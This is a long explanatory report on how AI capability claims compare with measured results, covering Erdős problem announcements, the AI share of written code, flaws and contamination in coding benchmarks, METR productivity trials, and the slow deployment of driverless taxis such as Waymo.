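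Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that an LLM had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. But the false claim was a poor guide to what happened next. By January 4, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

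On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, nine mathematicians published comments alongside the proof. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation, according to Quanta Magazine. Bloom also backed the result.

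Announcements that AI has solved an Erdős problem reveal little about how often AI succeeds. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, warns that these problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. A problem may therefore have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Tao also objects that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

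Several later results do provide a denominator:

| Test | Problems attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's best agent, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on problems open in August 2026 | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | 4,000 problems across mathematics | 372 claimed | 9.3% |

The first row comes from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The second comes from the most carefully controlled test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom chose its problems for their interest and difficulty, gave every model the same $300 budget per problem and allowed no human guidance. The four other AIs they tested solved none of the problems.

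The third row needs the most caution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says that only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency, and that OpenAI has not released data on which problems its agents failed to solve. Counting only those 127 lowers the rate to about 3%. The rates show that a system can produce historic results and still fail at nearly all problems in the same category, but they don't show a trend because the three sets of problems differ.

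### Ninety percent of the code

In his March 2025 talk, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. The deadline for the 90% forecast was about September 10, 2025. People often repeat the twelve-month claim as a forecast too, though he presented it only as a possibility.

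Several sources give figures to compare with the forecast. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, averaged what developers reported at more than 400 companies in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, counted changes to widely used open-source software that were explicitly labelled as involving AI, so his figure is a minimum. In January, Fortune (2026) gave a rough range for businesses other than Anthropic. A second Fortune article (2026), published two days later, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson on the company's own share.

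| Code | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US GitHub users (Daniotti and colleagues) | December 2024 | 30% |
| Most businesses other than Anthropic (Fortune) | January 2026 | 20% to 40% |
| DX's company survey (DX) | First quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| DX's company survey (DX) | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
| Labelled changes to critical open-source software (Nesbitt) | July 2026 | At least 5% |
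| Anthropic, merged code (Redwood Research's estimate) | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, company-wide (Fortune) | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
| Anthropic, merged code (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Over 80% |

The prediction was clearly wrong about all code. Whether it was right about Anthropic depends on what counts. Anthropic missed the deadline for *merged* code, which is code that programmers have accepted into a shared project, and may not have reached 90% even by May 2026. Redwood Research thought the share in October 2025 was closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counts scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Anthropic also cites such scripts to explain why its leaders had publicly said "90% or more" when it had measured over 80%. It considers its measurement conservative because it can't trace every line that Claude wrote.

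Amodei was less careful about the distinction. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles repeated the first statement.

How much should this count against him? Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving a chance of about 65% that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Suppose a sceptic had given the actual outcome 75%. A standard way to compare the two is the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio of their probabilities:

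log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

The sceptic gave slightly more than twice as much probability to the right answer. That is a small advantage, and it would take several more like it to show that the sceptic was the better forecaster. Redwood Research is more worried by Amodei's unwillingness to say plainly that his prediction was wrong.

Many people also misunderstood his forecast, which was mostly about adoption. He complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer programmers. In the original talk, he had said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure. He told Patel that the share of code written by AI was "a very weak criterion" and that coding models sped up work overall by perhaps 15% to 20%. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that developers who used AI for 30% of their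 code submitted only 2.4% more changes.

Even the people who measure AI's share of code can overstate a trend. DX said the typical size of a code submission "nearly doubled" in a year, but by its own figures the size rose 64%, from 44 lines to 72.

### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

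Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" can mean anything from having the central idea to tidying up someone else's. The dispute is about where Claude's work falls in that range, and to settle it, an outsider would need to know what the group told Claude and what Claude added. Bloom could refute the Erdős claim quickly because the earlier solutions were already in print, but outsiders can't check a private exchange between scientists and a chatbot that way. For now, the announcement is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own.

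### Dismissals that failed

In January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that training on text alone could never teach a machine some obvious facts about the world. His example was that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT, whose underlying model had learned from text, could answer such questions. LeCun's broader argument, that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on this example, but he had chosen it to show what they couldn't do.

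*OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) is a milder case. Two days after Bloom's correction spread through the press, Olson wrote that GPT-5 had simply taken its answers from the internet, and that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines looked "ever fuzzier". She was right about the ten problems, and she made no dated forecast that could fail. But a reader who concluded from her column that LLMs were far from doing original mathematics would have been wrong within three months.

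In a fast-moving field, a false claim about current capabilities can become true while people are still arguing about it. Companies that exaggerate therefore damage their reputations less than they would in a slower field. For the same reason, it is risky to treat every exposed exaggeration as a sign that progress is slow.

### Does coverage change beliefs?

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control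 of AI had grown.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither checked whether the articles were accurate. Optimistic coverage isn't necessarily exaggerated. A reader in 2018 who believed the more optimistic articles about AI and language might have made better forecasts than one who ignored them.

Health researchers have better evidence on how exaggeration spreads. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 university press releases on health research with the studies they described and the news stories that followed. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The researchers found little evidence that exaggeration won more coverage. In three randomized trials, Boutron and colleagues (2019) gave patients and carers news stories about medical treatments, with or without misleadingly positive wording. The positive wording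 raised their ratings of how likely the treatment was to help by roughly two points on a 0–10 scale.

So exaggerated news can change beliefs, at least about an unfamiliar drug and just after people read it. The effect may be different for AI, since people hear about AI constantly, can try it themselves and know that companies have products to sell. The closest experiment on AI is Dreyfuss and Raux's small game with the human-like and "black box" versions, but it measured how people used the AI rather than how fast they expected it to improve.

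Surveys give some reason to doubt that hype has made the public expect too much. On most of the LEAP panel's questions, Americans expected less progress than experts did. This isn't conclusive, because they might have expected even less without the hype. After years of failed promises, people could also have learned to discount true claims along with false ones.

There is therefore very little causal evidence on AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to read an exaggerated, accurate or dismissive account of the same result, ask them for dated predictions about AI, and ask again a month later to see whether any difference lasted. The October 2025 Erdős claim would suit a pilot because a false version, a correction and a dismissive column already exist, and researchers know what happened next.

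## Why do gains measured in tests shrink in real work?

An accurate claim about a benchmark score can still mislead people about how much work AI will save them. Tests leave out parts of a job, some of their questions are faulty, and an average score doesn't show how often a system fails partway through a long task. A poorly set up test can also make a system look worse than it is. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can measure both how AI systems perform in tests and what programmers produce with them.

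### What automatic scoring leaves out

Benchmarks are much cheaper to run if a computer can mark the answers. One weakness METR lists is that benchmarks may therefore cover only the narrow range of tasks that are cheap to mark. In programming, marking usually means running *tests*, short programs that check whether new code behaves as it should.

Code can pass its tests and still be unfinished. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR mentions preliminary evidence that agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could often write the core of a change to a real open-source project correctly. But they typically left out important documentation, broke the project's style rules or omitted tests that the project needed. The project's maintainers would have to fix these problems or send the code back, while a score based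 only on whether the code works would count it as a success.

Test tasks are also usually self-contained. METR cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI sped programmers up by 56%. The programmers had to write a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. LLMs' training data probably contains many similar servers, and few programmers spend much of their working time writing them.

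### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs in the 2025 forecasting survey, has 500 problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of each problem and the existing code, but not the tests its solution must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

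Engineers working with OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for whole features that the description had left out.

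The 59.4% applies only to those 138 hard problems, so it comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Anyone who concluded from that slowdown that AI had stopped getting better at programming may have been misled by the test's limits.

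Some scores were also too high, because models had already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, what the models would have scored without either flaw can't be determined from the audit.

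OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with longer tasks. It then audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

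The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized answers. But the same faults were there when the best score was 23.3%, so they can't easily explain the 57-point rise. They give more reason to doubt the 80.3% score than the improvement, unless newer models had also seen more of the answers.

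### Twenty steps in a row

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. (The 320 minutes given earlier comes from a later set.) Someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five can trust it only with tasks less than a tenth as long. News stories usually quote the longer figure, even though few employers would accept a 50% failure rate.

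If one mistake ruins a long job, the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as in the ten-step problems described earlier. This table shows that chance for longer jobs.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time sounds nearly perfect, but it would fail at almost two-thirds of 20-step jobs. People can therefore overestimate what it can do today and underestimate how much a small improvement in reliability will help.

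The table assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the system catches and fixes half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Coding agents can do some of this by running tests and trying again. A person can catch errors too, but the time spent checking reduces the saving.

METR's figures suggest that errors aren't independent either. If Opus 4.5 had simply had the same chance of a fatal slip in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of

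289 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 93 minutes.

The actual figure was 27. The model must have failed at more short tasks than random slips would explain, probably because it couldn't do some of them at all. Trying again won't help with those, but a user may learn to avoid them.

Partial credit can hide failures too. Imagine 100 jobs with ten equal parts each. One system completes eight parts of every job, while another finishes 80 jobs and doesn't start the other 20. Both score 80% with partial credit, but the first hasn't finished a single job. Testers can give partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean that a system finishes most of its tasks. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the world's best computer use model, but a buyer can't tell from that claim how often it finishes a task.

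### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Tests can also understate ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came mainly from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

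The two famous scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. This table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The score depended heavily on effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for maximum effort. Most of Astra's problem with the Standard harness was that it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning, but anyone who had seen only those scores might have concluded that it was still fairly bad at learning new games.

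The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for measuring progress from one model to the next. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge jump, and admits that TNW made the same mistake.

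Even a score of 99.9% only measures performance on games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warns that these games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

To find out what AI does for real work, researchers have to observe people doing it. METR's trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

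1. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, which took two hours each on average.
2. They predicted how long every task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. If they could, they chose their own tools. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
5. They submitted the finished code, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

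The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look good by choosing easier ones or splitting one task into three. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
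| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers barely changed their minds after months of experience. They may have confused less effort with less time, since some said working with AI was easier. METR's screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and the AI often lacked background knowledge they took for granted.

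The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been very small. The programmers also reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, although METR checked some of the times against the recordings. METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true.

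Other trials had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received an AI tool that suggested code as they typed. Developers using the tool completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). The number of completed tasks can rise if people break their work into smaller pieces, which is why METR fixed the tasks in advance. But the company trials included far more people, and less experienced developers gained the most. AI could easily have helped many of them while slowing down METR's 16 experts.

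### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

The 2025 result is now out of date. METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference.

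However, METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit of AI, partly because some programmers refused to take part. In addition, between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so it saves her 38% overall. If she leaves those four tasks out of the trial because she is unwilling to do them without AI, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

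METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without it, and one programmer completed none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task took.

METR believes AI probably speeds programmers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown therefore can't be assumed to hold for today's AI. The refusals don't prove a large speed-up either, because the programmers in the first trial also liked AI and were wrong about how much time it saved.

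### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. His measure was how many *pull requests*, or proposed sets of changes to a project, each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

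Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers also compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Most of that gain came gradually as people used the tools more, with a jump of only about 12% when they started.

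The developers were not assigned AI at random, and being productive may lead people to use it more. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, including no limits on how much developers could spend on it. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

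The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company relied increasingly on AI for reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

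Code quality didn't obviously suffer, since developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. This suggests that sudden breakdowns didn't become more common, but problems that make code harder to maintain might take years to appear. The researchers also had no measure of what the extra code was worth.

The gain also depended on the project's age. Developers produced 44% more in projects that began in 2022 or later, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The programmers in METR's first trial worked on projects that were ten years old on average, which may partly explain why AI did so little for them.

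### More code than finished software

We can't tell from the single company whether more code leads to more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines this question by combining GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with records of when they started using AI. It matches each developer with a similar one from exactly a year earlier, when AI use was less common.

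The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table compares developers' average output after adopting all three with what it would have been without them. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version for people to use.

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
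| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So someone who counted lines of code would report that AI had made programmers 17 times as productive, while counting releases would give a gain of 30%. The gain clearly shrinks from one row to the next, though the exact numbers are uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt AI.

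Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by how poorly AI output can replace the human work that comes after it. They summarise this with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. For a single stage of production, such a relationship could look like this:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. (The equal weights are invented.) If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, but an infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling, because after that there aren't enough people to deal with the rest.

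The number of releases may understate the gain somewhat. Pull requests rose much more than releases, so a typical release probably contains nearly twice as many changes as before, and a bigger release may be more useful. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The marketplace data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which could be where AI helps most.

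### Novices in a biology laboratory

Similar gaps may exist outside programming. LLMs do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. They were randomly assigned to use the internet with or without LLMs.

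In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference means very little. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this could also be chance. The researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

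The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models, despite their high test scores, did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It is also weak evidence about the risk from 2026 models, which are considerably more capable.

### How well people judge their own results

METR's programmers misjudged how much time they had saved, and people can also misjudge how good their answers are. *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026) describes an experiment in which 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from the US law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that hadn't used AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their results less accurately. The comparison population wasn't randomly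 assigned, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the overconfidence.

This matters for surveys of AI's benefits, which mostly rely on what users say. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period when METR measured a slowdown among experienced programmers. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different people doing different work, but the survey can't show that its respondents judged AI's effect on their work any better than the programmers did.

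METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

An employee who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week might truthfully report an enormous gain in speed. But if the chart wasn't worth a week of the employee's time, the employer has gained less than a week's worth of work. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their team's work has become, because managers are closer to the decision about whether AI is worth its cost. That may help, although a manager who has promised to double output has an incentive to see an improvement.

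## Why does a working demonstration take years to become a common product?

Even a system that does well in real work can take decades to reach most of the people who might use it. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen US cities, but they are still a tiny fraction of traffic.

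### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks distinguishes four time scales: research (10 to 20 years), hype (about a year), deployment at scale (20 years or more for software, longer for hardware) and reshaping the economy (more than 50 years). Once an idea works in the laboratory, researchers find improvements every six months or so, which makes the whole field seem to move at that pace.

His own examples fit these durations only loosely.

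| Example | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | First mathematical model, 1943 | The basic design still in use, 1960 | 17 |
| Deep learning | That design, 1960 | Beats other methods at labelling images, 2012 | 52 |
| Robot map-making | First papers on the key idea, 1985 | Practical use, about 2015 | 30 |
| Linux, a free operating system | Development begins, 1991 | Microsoft adopts it, 2012 | 21 |
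| Self-driving cars | Motorway demonstration, 1987 | Still rare, 2026 | 39 so far |

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes his own experience with robot map-making. A robot that tracks its own movements gradually loses its place. In 1985, he and a French team independently proposed that a robot could correct its earlier position estimates whenever it recognised somewhere it had already been. Hundreds of people then worked for 20 years to make this practical.

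The lengths depend heavily on when Brooks starts and stops counting. Microsoft sold the main rival to Linux, so its adoption of Linux is a very late sign of success. An earlier sign would give a shorter time. His examples for the 50-year rule include sailing ships, domestic electricity and shipping containers, but he gives no dates that a reader could check. All of the examples succeeded, so they can't show how often a technology fails at this stage.

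Still, the rule predicts that LLMs will not reshape the economy before about 2072, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People will argue about what "reshape" means, and many workers could feel large effects long before then.

### From a motorway to half a million rides a week

Few people took self-driving cars seriously until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles on mock city streets. In 2012 Brooks rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo cars, which took him onto a freeway and safely back to the office. Someone judging by that ride alone could easily have thought the technology was almost ready.

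Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh of Sherwood News, doubling every six or seven months on average. Enthusiasts had been too optimistic for decades, but anyone who assumed the slow pace of the past would continue would have underestimated this growth.

Growth then seems to have slowed. In November, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put the figure at over 500,000, now across 15 US cities. Waymo tends to announce round numbers, so the true figure may be higher. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

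Waymo's whole fleet is only 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The United States has roughly 260 million cars, so Waymo operates about one in 58,000. Brooks wrote in August that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco alone, but the number on the city's streets must be much lower, since over 1,000 are in Los Angeles and the rest cover 14 other cities.

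### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18 predictions by industry executives, collected by Brooks | 2025 or earlier | None came true on time |
| Tesla: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Cut a month later to about 60 |
| Tesla: service in six more cities | End of 2025 | None |
| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | End of 2025 | Done |
| Waymo: service in five more named cities | End of 2026 | Done |
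| Waymo: 1 million rides a week | End of 2026 | Over 500,000 in November |

Waymo has kept its promises about where it would operate better than its promise about how many rides it would provide. Waymo (2025) said it was "on a path" to a million weekly rides by the end of 2026. The growth rate up to March would have taken it to about 1.3 million, so the target wasn't unreasonable. With a month to go, the forecast from FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, is that Waymo is very unlikely to reach a million.

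Company announcements can also sound firmer than they are. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was "laying the groundwork" for rides in more than 20 additional cities during the year, including Tokyo and London. A few test cars in each city would arguably count as laying the groundwork.

Tesla was still operating only in Austin in spring 2026, and only a few of its cars ran without a human monitor, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Tesla launched its purpose-built Cybercab there in the autumn, and federal regulators opened an investigation the next day.

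Brooks may have been slightly too cautious about Waymo this time. In July he expected it to reach ten cities in 2026, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. It is already in 15, so it would have to grow a little more than threefold. He will probably still be right that 50 cities won't have such a service before 2028, but Waymo is closer to that number than he expected.

### Situations that a demonstration never meets

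Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The company's own analysis covers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Yet on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Three of its taxis had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic.

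Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it began offering rides on California freeways in November 2025, paused them in May after earlier incidents at construction sites, recalled its cars in June and resumed the rides in July. After the November ban, it stopped freeway rides across the country.

Other unusual situations have caused trouble. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now asking whether the fix worked, because most of the violations happened after it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a Waymo car that obeyed a police officer's directions and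 then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer.

Suppose such a situation comes up once in a million miles. A 100-mile demonstration has a 1-in-10,000 chance of including it. Waymo's fleet would have met it about 270 times in 270 million miles, which Waymo estimates is a little over 300 lifetimes of driving, so a human driver would meet it about once in a lifetime. A person can usually improvise when a road worker waves a flag in an odd way, but engineers have to find out whether their software can.

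A good average record doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one type of situation. Waymo's safety figures are also weak evidence about freeways, where it has carried the public for only about ten months in total. The construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 injured nobody, though. And if Waymo's cars are much safer overall, keeping them off the road puts some people at greater risk, because they will travel with worse drivers instead.

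### Why it takes so long to prove safety

Suppose human drivers have a certain type of fatal crash once every 100 million miles. If a company's cars were only as safe as that, their chance of driving *m* miles without such a crash would be

e^(−*m* / 100 million).

A company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a single crash of this type before it could be 95% confident that its cars were safer than people. Cars that were only as safe as people would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo had driven fewer miles than that by June. After a major software update, a regulator could reasonably ask how many of the old miles still count.

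Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the process, but relying on them requires assumptions about how well they predict rare, serious crashes. A company selling a photo-editing app doesn't have this problem, because it can release the app and fix whatever users complain about.

### The people behind a driverless car

Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Remote staff advise the cars, customer service agents talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

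This works well as long as the cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help an hour, 17 people can handle all the requests. If a citywide problem means that each car needs 20 minutes, the company needs more than 330 people. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. The requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

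Remote help also affects whether one counts driverless taxis as having arrived.

| Meaning of "driverless" | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
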